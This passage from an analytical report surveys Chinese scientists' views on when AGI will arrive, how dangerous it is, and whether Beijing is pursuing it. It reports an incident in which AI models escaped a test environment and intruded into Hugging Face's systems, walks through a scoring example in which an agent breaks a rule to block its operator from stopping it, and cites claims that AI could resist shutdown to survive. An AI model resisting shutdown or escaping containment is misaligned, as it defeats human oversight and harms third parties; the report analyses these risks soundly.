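The gap also depended heavily on the question. Asian and North American respondents agreed almost exactly on when AI could replace truck drivers (about ten years), but for shop assistants, Asian respondents estimated ten years and North Americans 20. For AI researchers, whose work Zhipu is already trying to automate, Asian respondents estimated 109 years and North Americans 124. The Asian respondents therefore expected machines to do every task by about 2046 but not to take over their own job until about 2125.

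*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two later rounds of the survey, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In both, respondents who took their first degrees in Asia again expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. That figure isn't comparable with the 44-year gap from 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. The later rounds also have no separate result for China, and "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea.

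The eleven-year gap is smaller than the effect of rewording the question. In 2023, half the respondents were asked for the year by which the machines would have a given chance of arriving, and their 50 per cent date was 17 years away. The other half were asked for the chance of arrival by a fixed year, and their 50 per cent date was 34 years away. Respondents got their wording at random, so this probably doesn't explain why Asia's dates are earlier, but it is a good reason not to take the dates themselves very seriously.

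A smaller survey had similar results. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) report questioning two groups of Chinese AI researchers in 2020, mainly about AI modelled on the brain. The generalists split evenly between those who expected AGI in five to ten years and those who thought it would take longer. Specialists in brain-inspired AI leaned towards the longer estimate. Hannas and colleagues reasonably call the data "indeterminate", but half the generalists expected AGI by 2030 at a time when few people anywhere had used a large language model.

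These results may seem to conflict with the doubts of senior Chinese scientists partly because the usual comparison with Americans is unfair. People compare Chinese professors with the heads of American AI companies, who have never been typical of American researchers. In 2016 the ordinary American conference author was far more sceptical than the Chinese one. Doubt about present methods is common outside China too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the paper's own survey of 4,260 researchers around the world, in the summer of 2024, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed.

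Age may also be part of the explanation. Grace and colleagues found no effect of seniority in 2016, but their respondents had spent an average of under nine years in the field, so the survey can't have included many people like Zhang Bo, who was setting up an AI group in 1978.

### How a survey from 2021 became evidence of doubt

The largest Chinese survey on the subject comes from Zeng Yi's group. Zeng and Sun published it in 2023 as *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, but respondents answered it between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT. Zeng and Sun defined "strong AI" as AGI and superintelligence together, and AGI as AI that can complete every task humans can.

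Anyone with the link could take the survey, and the researchers spread it through WeChat, China's main messaging app, including among their own friends. Of the 1,032 valid questionnaires, only 29 per cent came from AI scholars and developers, while 38 per cent came from people outside research. So the respondents were mostly interested, educated people whom an AI ethics group could reach. They included 63 experts with honours from BAAI or one of three national AI and computing societies, and those bodies had helped to invite them.

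More than 76 per cent of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI could be achieved, and people in other fields gave similar answers. Among the honoured experts, the figure was 81 per cent. Those who said no mostly argued that machines can't have consciousness or emotions, or that the human brain is too complex to copy. One honoured expert's reason was that computer science still rests on mathematical logic.

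Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, misread the results on dates when they write that around 90 per cent of the participants believed strong AI would appear only "after 2120". The figure, 89 per cent, is the total share of participants who picked any date, including "after 2120". The misreading makes the participants seem more sceptical than they were, since the most popular answer was 2050, with "after 2120" second. Zeng and Sun word their own summary so badly that the mistake is easy to make.

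Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese scholars may be less optimistic than foreign ones, because an earlier international survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave a date of 2109 for AI scholars. But that date seems to be the year by which experts gave strong AI a 90 per cent chance, which isn't comparable to the share of people who pick a date at all. The comparison therefore gives no real support to the idea that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later.

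About 88 per cent of the AI scholars and developers chose a date for strong AI, although only a little over 76 per cent had said it was possible. Some apparently chose a date after saying it was impossible, but some of the difference may be because people could skip questions.

The honoured experts' answers on autonomous AI are more revealing. Zeng and Sun defined this as AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment, as animals do to varying degrees, and asked which animal it could match by 2030. Twenty-seven per cent of the experts said there would be no such AI by then, 21 per cent said it would match a fruit fly at most, and 16 per cent said a rat. Fewer than 5 per cent, about three people, said a human. This is probably the closest thing to a poll of the scientific establishment, and it shows that most of the experts believed in strong AI, though most didn't expect it soon. The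 answers are hard to check against what has happened since, because a language model might not count as autonomous in this sense even now.

### Should anyone build it?

Seventy-seven per cent of Zeng and Sun's participants thought strong AI should be developed, and so did 79 per cent of the honoured experts. Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64 per cent, but only about 55 of them took part. Supporters expected higher productivity, less drudgery and help with natural disasters.

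Hannas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from statements by 11 Chinese scientists, arguing that the research establishment "both welcomes and is working toward" general AI. Tan Tieniu, a former deputy director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls the move from narrow to general AI an inevitable trend and a major challenge. Shi Luping of Tsinghua thinks new nanodevices make this the best time to develop general AI. Even Zeng Yi, a prominent advocate of AI safety, argues that some general ability could make a system more robust in situations its designers did not foresee.

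Hannas and colleagues chose these quotations, so we can't infer from them how common such views are. Several of the scientists run laboratories that work on general or brain-inspired AI, and two of them, Zhu Songchun and Dong Le, lead the same institute. Some of the others were talking about connecting human brains to computers. None of the quotations includes a date for AGI. Hannas and colleagues also use "general AI" for any broadly capable software that can cope with new situations, even if it falls short of human abilities. The collection is decent evidence that leading scientists wanted more general AI in 2022, but it provides almost no evidence of when they expected it to match human abilities.

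Students have been at least as positive. On 18–20 April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University through message boards open only to current students. Eighty per cent agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7 per cent disagreed. Forty-three per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 35 per cent supported it.

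Only half the students agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, while 33 per cent disagreed. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were more doubtful than those at Peking University. Zeng and Sun found a similar pattern three years earlier, when scientists and AI developers were more likely than humanities scholars to say that strong AI would never arrive. Knowing the technology well seems to have made some people in China more sceptical about how far it will advance. It is unclear whether that is still true after two years of AI agents.

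The respondents were students from every field at two elite universities, so the results don't represent the views of Chinese AI researchers or the Chinese public, though they may reflect the views of some future officials.

### The answer on danger depends on the question

Survey figures on whether AI could destroy humanity range from 3 per cent to 72 per cent, in large part because the surveys asked different questions.

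| When, and who | Question in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Chinese participants | Does strong AI pose existential risks to humans? | 68% yes |
| 2021, honoured experts among them | The same | 72% yes |
| 2023, conference authors with Asian first degrees | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Median 10% |
| 2023, conference authors with North American or European first degrees | The same | Median 5% |
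| April 2024, Tsinghua and Peking University students | Could AI eventually pose a threat to the human race? | 17% agreed |
| Summer 2024, AI researchers worldwide | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

The figures of 68 per cent in 2021 and 17 per cent in 2024 don't show a collapse in Chinese concern, because the two surveys used different questions. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI would be dangerous if it existed. The students had to judge AI in general, and half of them weren't convinced that it would ever outsmart people. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The 3 per cent figure isn't comparable with either, because a researcher who takes extinction seriously may still worry more about misuse or jobs.

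Even the students were less dismissive than the 17 per cent figure suggests. When Corvino and Li asked which of AI's risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy. However, the students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

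People can also think strong AI is dangerous and still want it. About 69 per cent of Zeng and Sun's participants believed that strong AI could live in harmony with humans, roughly the same share as saw an existential risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 per cent must have held both views. Similarly, the conference authors with Asian degrees gave extinction a higher chance than their Western-educated colleagues did, but also gave a higher chance to an "extremely good" outcome, at a median of 15 per cent against 10.

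Sixty-one per cent of the students disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26 per cent agreed. Corvino and Li interpret the disagreement as a belief that safety requires the two countries to work together. Many students probably did mean that, but a student who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed.

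This question and the one on whether the government should regulate AI, which 85 per cent supported, are the most politically sensitive in the survey, and both results match official policy. The answers were anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of repercussions may have influenced some replies. They also point out that support for regulating AI is high in the United States, where that fear is a weaker explanation.

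### The survey that nobody has done

A newer survey by O'Donovan and colleagues included about 300 people working in China, or 8 per cent of the respondents who said where they worked. But the questionnaire was only in English, and the published results don't separate the answers from China from the rest. The researchers also responded in the summer of 2024, before most of the progress that changed minds at Zhipu.

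Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of conference authors, the forecast date for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Chinese researchers have probably brought their dates forward since 2021 as well, but nobody can say by how much, or whether they now expect AGI sooner or later than Americans do. It is also unclear whether Huang Tiejun and Zhang Yaqin speak for most of their colleagues, or whether researchers in Beijing hold different views from Chinese graduates in California.

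A new survey would still be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists the usual problems, including experts' lack of a track record in predicting AGI. This matters less if the aim is to learn what Chinese experts believe, since a mistaken belief can influence policy as much as a correct one. How respondents are selected and how questions are worded matter more, and the existing surveys are weak on both.

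None of these surveys shows whether people who expect AGI late care less about an international agreement, which is the most serious gap for questions of cooperation. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people when they expect AGI and how much they care about an agreement, in Chinese as well as English, with AGI clearly defined. A survey of experts in both countries, proposed in July 2026, could do this.

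## Do scientists who doubt AGI is near also dismiss its dangers?

Most of the prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that AGI is near still think AI is dangerous. Zhang Bo, who sees severe technical obstacles to building machines that can bear responsibility, believes people have already lost control of much simpler machines. Zeng Yi denies that present AI understands anything but warns that it could end the human race.

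When AGI will arrive, whether it could escape human control and what people should do now are separate questions. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may think disaster is likely once it arrives, or that weaker systems will do serious damage before then. People who fear disaster may still want to build AGI quickly, because they expect defences to keep up or think falling behind would be worse. A late arrival reduces only the risk that AGI will escape control in the next few years.

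### Zeng Yi's two warnings

Zeng now teaches at Renmin University and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that generative AI seems intelligent but has no real understanding. *人工智能安全风险凸显* ("AI safety risks come to the fore") (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) describes a related point he made at a forum in Beijing on 25 July 2026. He said that AI is a mirror of human society, and that a model's behaviour reflects statistical patterns in internet text, not values it has formed itself.

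Zeng gave his fullest warning about superintelligence in an interview that the *People's Daily* published on 9 January 2026; China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts it in English. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. Superintelligence, in his view, would surpass people in every respect and be something like a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often couldn't follow. He warns that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

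Zeng thinks engineers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation by attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses and testing again. But he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of giving models acceptable values, to fail with superintelligence. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. People can't reliably grade answers they don't understand, which is one reason to agree with Zeng. His own reason is that rules imposed from outside would produce only compliance, so a self-aware system would need moral intuition and empathy that it had developed itself. Nobody knows how to build a system that develops these, so he wants developers to slow down.

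His second warning doesn't depend on superintelligence. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction has always existed, because nobody has yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions. The speech appears in 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed").

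Zeng's doubts about present AI are consistent with both warnings. A virus can kill millions without understanding anything, and a program trained on the internet could manipulate people without understanding them. The shortcomings of today's models are also weak evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet. The idea of the mirror even explains how a model with no malice of its own could reproduce human malice. Zeng's team has listed 176 types of harmful human behaviour and found fewer than 30 in large models so far, so he infers that many risks have yet to surface. That inference is shakier, because some human vices may need a body or a family, and models may never acquire them.

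Other parts of his position are less consistent. In January he treated consciousness as a mark of the dangerous kind of AI, but the danger he described in July does not require it. If an unconscious system can exploit people's weaknesses, an unconscious AGI would presumably be much better at it. Calling AGI a tool with broad uses therefore makes it sound safer than his own argument implies.

Zeng also says that AI should never decide for people, yet he wants to give it moral judgement. At the July forum he proposed building models that can perceive themselves, take another's perspective and feel empathy. An AI that never makes decisions would have little use for moral judgement, though it could serve as a safeguard if people lose control. That is sensible, but a machine that perceives itself is also a step towards the life-like being he wants to delay. He argues that AI should never decide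 because no AI is completely safe, but that reasoning would also rule out autopilots and lifts, which are not completely safe either.

Zeng wants caution now because the worst outcome would be irreversible and nobody has a method for preventing it. This reason would still hold if superintelligence were 40 years away, though caution would be somewhat less urgent.

### Losing control of simple machines

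Zhang Bo reached a similar conclusion for more technical reasons. In a 2022 speech, given before ChatGPT's release and translated by Logogram, he said he had expected people to lose control of robots only once the robots were about as intelligent as humans. But he said people had already lost control while machines were still crude, because neural networks are so hard to steer. He called the problem "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern".

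Zhang used "control" to mean dealing with problems such as biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, a much more modest goal than preventing extinction. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. He wanted laws and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse, and rigorous testing and supervision throughout development to prevent accidents.

Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which Logogram thinks he probably means long-term goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. Zhang sees a built-in conflict between intelligence and control, since a machine can't become intelligent without some freedom and initiative. His doubts about the technology are part of the reason for his concern, because a system that is opaque and easily fooled is both a poor candidate for AGI and unsafe to put in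 charge of a power station.

Fang Binxing, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is known abroad as the main architect of China's internet censorship system. In a 2020 text on AI safety and security, he wrote that AI could evolve to the point where it defends its "right to survive" and harms people to protect itself. He warned that it could then fight humanity, with disastrous results. His argument assumes that AI would first develop a need to survive.

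An AI-generated article on the portal Sina attributes a stronger claim to Fang, that a system able to plan can treat human intervention as an obstacle without being conscious (数码评审团, 2026, *前沿AI以后发展成超级智能，真的会反噬人类生存吗？* ["If frontier AI becomes superintelligent, will it really turn on humanity?"]). The article cites no speech or paper, so Fang may never have put it this way.

The argument is good regardless of who made it. Suppose a designer gives an agent 10 points for finishing a task and takes away 2 for breaking a rule, and an operator tries to stop the agent halfway. If the agent lets itself be stopped, it scores nothing. If it breaks a rule to block the operator and then finishes, it scores 8. Even with only a one-in-four chance of finishing, blocking the operator is worth half a point on average, so an agent that simply maximises its score will do it, even if it has no wish to live. A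 penalty of more than 10 points would solve this case, but the designer would have to anticipate and penalise every way an agent might evade an operator.

OpenAI acknowledged that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Chinese state television's website asked unnamed experts whether AI that launches attacks has become self-aware. They said it had not, according to 羊城晚报's *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* (2026) ("AI going out of control doesn't mean it has become conscious"). Researchers had given the model a task, and it planned its own approach and carried it out.

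The experts were correcting a misunderstanding, but their explanation isn't very reassuring, because it means an AI can break into another company's computers without having a mind. Wu Hequan, another academician of engineering, seems to recognize this risk. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he says large models rely mainly on statistics and lack genuine perception, but he still worries about agents.

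### Slow the spear or strengthen the shield?

Huang Tiejun, who expects full AGI around 2045, wrote about its dangers well before most of his colleagues did. In 2021 he and six co-authors traced them to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" nobody can control. They also considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI very rapidly becomes more capable by improving itself, and concluded that the default result would be catastrophic.

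In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. But by mid-2025 he was saying that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the right response is a stronger shield. Logogram found no sign that he regretted signing the letter, which he credited, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5.

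The shield metaphor fits some dangers better than others. A company can use AI to find and repair the flaws that an attacker's AI would exploit. It is much less clear what could shield people from a system that outthinks its makers, other than another such system that they have some reason to trust. Huang also wants as much investment in handling AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubts this will happen. BAAI, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research.

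Zhou Bowen has a similar idea, the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The law is hard to apply because the angle depends on the units, and safety has no standard unit. His laboratory's roadmap is a little more specific. Engineers first train a model to behave roughly as intended, then add ways to inspect and correct it, and finally get it to check its own reasoning against human values. Logogram is right that the roadmap identifies areas of research and isn't a plan, but Zhou funds that research, including much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

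### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Few senior Chinese scientists have argued at any length that existential risk is nonsense. The more common objection is about priorities. Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, raised it in an October 2026 interview with the magazine Caixin. The headline of the interview, Xu Luyi (2026), *对话龚克* ("A conversation with Gong Ke"), calls failing to develop AI the greatest danger of all. Gong argues that nobody can make AI absolutely safe, so a society that insists on absolute safety will stand still. He wants regulators to be able to change rules quickly and engineers to build ethical requirements into their designs.

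This is a strong argument about most technologies. People learned to make aircraft safe by flying them and investigating the crashes, and they would never have flown if they had waited for a perfectly safe aircraft. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better diagnosis. But the argument only works if people survive their mistakes and can correct them, which Zeng denies in the case of superintelligence. Gong and Zeng could disagree about this even if they agreed on when superintelligence will arrive.

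Chen Xiaoping, who runs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, worries about what AI is already doing. According to 招 and colleagues, he listed four risks at the July forum. Opaque models that can act through agents make industrial accidents routine and blur who is responsible for them. Failures in intelligent infrastructure could endanger the public, AI could widen social divisions, and people's poor understanding of the technology makes the other three risks worse. He recommends that generative AI have properly labelled training data, meet the requirements of the field it works in, and have human checks where necessary.

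Chen's list doesn't include extinction, but he didn't call it a distraction. The case for his priorities is that regulators have limited time and know far more about supervising a hospital's software than a superintelligence. Still, testing before deployment and a reliable way for people to take over would help with both.

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, writes in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026) ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas") that some other scholars dismiss superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. Yang agrees that companies' use of the media to build up a fantasy is a real problem, but thinks that dwelling on it misdirects the discussion.

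Yang himself takes the danger seriously. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) reviews proposals that include feeding models synthetic data to slow them down and using weaker AI to align stronger AI. The second is difficult because the weaker system must control the stronger one. Yang proposes that a superintelligence ordered to shut down should treat "humans as ends" and comply, without copying itself or talking people out of the shutdown. This describes the desired behaviour well but doesn't explain how to produce it.

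The bluntest sceptic is Fang Zhouzi, a popular science writer from outside the scientific establishment who is known for exposing academic fraud. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (2026) ("How great is the danger of AI really?"), he says that people who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity have seen too much science fiction. He thinks present AI isn't truly intelligent, let alone on its way to superintelligence. But he also thinks that AI going out of control could cause a major disaster, and that this is increasingly likely because companies want models that write their own successors without human help. He compares this process to biological evolution, which nobody controls. So even he rejects only the risk of extinction, and the lack of real intelligence he cites as his reason wouldn't prevent the process he fears.

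Fang Zhouzi also repeats a joke from the head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. He said that hearing AI developers talk about the dangers of AI is like hearing an air-conditioner salesman talk about global warming. Companies advertise the power of their products when they warn about them, so it is reasonable to discount their warnings. The joke applies less to professors, though Zhang Bo's security company and Zeng's safety institute also benefit from public concern. Hugging Face has an interest too, since its business depends on people sharing models freely.

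### What Chinese scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. After the first one, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

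At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI. They proposed five red lines:

- No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI should unduly increase its own power and influence.
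- No AI should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI should carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- No AI should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Events have since come close to crossing two of these lines. Whether the intrusion at Hugging Face crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm it did, which shows how hard the lines would be to enforce. Zhipu's agents, which improved their own serving software in September 2026, probably stayed within the line on self-improvement because people reviewed every high-risk change. The "fully self-training" model that Zhipu wants next would be harder to defend as within that line. It is also impossible to shut down every copy of a model once a company has published its weights (the numbers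 that make it work), and the best models with published weights are Chinese.

Meetings followed in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed this too.

Yao, a Turing Award winner and the most eminent of the Chinese signatories, said in July 2024 that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, according to The Economist. Zhang Yaqin once suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium, and said that every technology is like nuclear technology in this respect. Yet he looks forward to robots and a two-day working week. A document from his institute, Tsinghua AIR, written after ChatGPT appeared, put true AGI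 ten or even twenty years away, so his concern evidently didn't depend on a short timeline.

The signatures are very weak evidence of when the signatories expect AGI. "Within our lifetimes" is compatible with AGI in 2030 or 2055. The 2025 call applies to superintelligence, not AGI, which suits anyone who, like Zeng, regards AGI as a useful tool. A scientist who thinks superintelligence is far off also has little to lose by supporting a ban, while a company like Zhipu would have much more to lose.

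| Scientist | When? | Could AI escape control? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | No date | Yes, and cause extinction | Slow down; keep decisions with people |
| Zhang Bo | No date; severe obstacles | It already has, in a modest sense | Test, supervise and restrict |
| Huang Tiejun | About 2045 | Yes | A pause in 2023; stronger defences since |
| Zhou Bowen | Stages without dates | Yes, if safety falls behind | Advance safety as fast as capability |
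| Zhang Yaqin | About 2029 for intellectual work | Yes | Red lines; no superintelligence for now |
| Andrew Yao | No date | Yes | The same |
| Gong Ke | No date | Absolute safety is impossible | Keep developing; adjust the rules quickly |
| Chen Xiaoping | No date | Accidents and failing infrastructure | Technical standards and human checks |
| Fang Zhouzi | Not with present AI | Yes, but not to the point of extinction | Ignore talk of doomsday |

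Scientists' views on when AGI will arrive don't predict how dangerous they think it is. Zhang Yaqin's and Huang's estimates are more than 15 years apart, yet both fear a catastrophe. Scientists disagree mainly about what to do now, and their positions depend mostly on whether they think people would get a second chance after a serious failure.

### How common is each view?

A list of names can't show how many Chinese scientists think this way. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), the best-known attempt to compare them with Americans, has the same weakness. Wasil and Durgin first searched for 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, and took further search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment", from the results. They gave priority to officials, senior professors and others likely to advise the government, and translated statements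 that had no English version. They concluded that experts in both countries worry about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control.

But Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they could find only worried people. They say they weren't trying to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. They took the four Chinese scientists they quote by name, Zhang Yaqin, Fang Binxing, Zeng Yi and Zhang Bo, from a website that collects Chinese views on AI safety, so someone had already selected them. Wasil and Durgin may well be right that those who fear existential risk are an "influential minority", but they can't establish that from statements selected this way.

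The comparison also uses different kinds of sources for each country. All five American quotations about risk come from members of Congress or witnesses at their hearings, and one of those witnesses, Yoshua Bengio, works in Montreal. Four of the seven Chinese quotations come from scientists, and the other three come from a single technical standard. Two of those three are about illegal or politically unacceptable content.

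Their collection is still enough to refute the claim that nobody in China discusses these dangers, because that takes only a few clear examples, however the researchers found them. Thomas Mahnken, who heads an American defence think tank, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks", and the examples show he was wrong.

Counting the sceptics is harder, because a scientist who dismisses existential risk has little reason to write about it. As a rough guide, about 18 of the 63 honoured experts in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey did not say that strong AI would pose an existential risk, and presumably hardly any of them have published an essay explaining why.

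## Is the Chinese state aiming for AGI?

Since 2017, China's national plans have mentioned 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. None of the main plans gives it a budget or a deadline. Even so, some analysts think AGI is a firm goal of the Chinese state, while others think Beijing mainly wants ordinary AI in as many factories, hospitals and offices as possible.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A government can want AGI eventually without racing to build it, just as many governments want fusion power. There is fairly good evidence that Beijing wants AGI eventually, but almost no public evidence of a crash programme to build it.

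### The case that AGI is a state goal

Hannas and Chang's team at CSET looked for evidence in what Chinese scientists publish. They listed about a dozen areas related to human thinking, such as memory, common sense and learning from few examples, and searched Chinese and English databases for relevant papers from 2018 to 2022. Experts judged the results, and the team discarded thousands of papers on routine subjects such as self-driving cars and drones. It then looked for other work by the scientists who wrote the best papers. The final collection had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors and covered every area on the list. The team concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

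The study shows that many Chinese scientists were working on problems that matter for AGI, but it is weaker evidence of what the state wants. The team chose papers for their relevance to AGI and acknowledges that they don't represent Chinese AI research in general. The team also didn't run the same search for any other country, so we can't tell whether China was unusual. One of the most prolific authors in the collection, Zeng Yi, wants developers of superintelligence to slow down.

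The study probably also exaggerates how much of this work happens in Beijing. It attributes 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the total, to five institutions there. But 587 is the sum of the five institutions' totals, so a paper by authors from two of them is counted twice.

In October 2022, the Chinese government made Zhu Songchun's institute, BIGAI, the host of the country's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. A government that considered AGI a fantasy would be unlikely to name a national laboratory after it. However, Zhu is pursuing AGI by developing a simulated child called Tong Tong, which is very different from what American companies are building.

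A later CSET paper, *Wuhan's AI Development*, goes further and treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that China and the United States are in a race to AGI. It attributes that goal to China's national government as well. But in early 2025 all of DeepSeek's money came from its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, so DeepSeek's ambitions are little evidence of the government's.

Matthew Johnson (2025) uses policy documents to make the case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that adoption and advanced research support each other. Useful products earn the money and public support that a long research effort needs, so a government that promotes adoption may also be serious about AGI. This is a good argument, and Yu makes a related one in *Qiushi*, that factories using AI produce data that can improve later models.

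Some of the best examples in Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation come from local governments. In May 2023, the city of Beijing promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径), including brain-inspired systems and AI with a body. In April 2025, Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI into subfields, including embodied, scientific and spatial intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024.

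Johnson is less convincing when he reads AGI into texts that don't mention it. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Both kinds already exist, but Johnson concludes that the ministry made AGI part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". He also cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty, as evidence of what the Party-state believes, but Alibaba does not speak for the Party.

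### The case that Beijing isn't racing

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, presents the opposing view, contrasting China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. ChinaTalk had staged a debate over this view in early 2025 between two invented characters, a "Believer" and a "Skeptic".

The best evidence against the view that the Chinese state is aiming for AGI is how little money it had set aside for this. After the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 in 2023, the industry ministry made it a focus of a funding round, along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. An earlier national AI "megaproject" cost about $300 million and paid for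 dozens of small projects.

One argument that the Chinese state is aiming for AGI is that in January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. But some of that takes the form of loans, bonds and insurance, and it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The total averages $28 billion a year, while four American companies have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

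ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, but its definition of a believer in AGI made that case easier to argue. The believer had to show that Chinese policymakers expect AI to surpass humans in essentially every area of thinking, probably within years, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. A government patiently funding research towards AGI in the 2040s would not meet this definition.

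One of the sceptic's facts is also out of date. In early 2025 nobody in China was building a cluster of 100,000 chips, but by September 2026 Zhipu was running its models on one that large. This shows that Chinese companies can now assemble computing power on that scale, but it is not evidence of a state programme, because Zhipu was using the cluster for a commercial service.

In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026) proposes three tests of whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. If it were, it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, take over company data centres to pool their computing power, and stop labs from giving away their best models. In February 2026, Beijing was instead limiting H200 imports to help Chinese chipmakers, leaving data centres in company hands, and promoting open models.

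The chip test shows that Beijing is not in a hurry, but it may still want AGI. A government that expected AGI in two years would probably take every chip it could get. One that expected it in 15 years might sensibly accept slower progress now to avoid depending on American chips later.

The third test may soon give a different result. In July 2026 Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, but the press reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Restrictions would change this policy, though a government might also impose them just to protect its companies from foreign competitors.

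### What the official texts contain

| Text | Key phrase | Is 通用人工智能 named? | Money or date attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | Yes, as a research topic | None |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | 重视通用人工智能发展 ("attach importance to developing general AI") | Yes, as something to develop | None |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" | No | None |
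| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | "reshape human production and life patterns" | No | None; its dates concern the spread of AI |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI") | Yes, as something to explore | None |
| Yu in *Qiushi*, May 2026 | From "passive training" to "self-evolution" | Not in his account of current trends | Not a spending plan |

CSET says the 2017 plan named general AI as a key to dominating the field worldwide. Chan replies that the term appears only once, in passing. The wording supports Chan, since the plan uses the term for a research topic in mathematics and theory. The plan's 2030 deadline is for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation.

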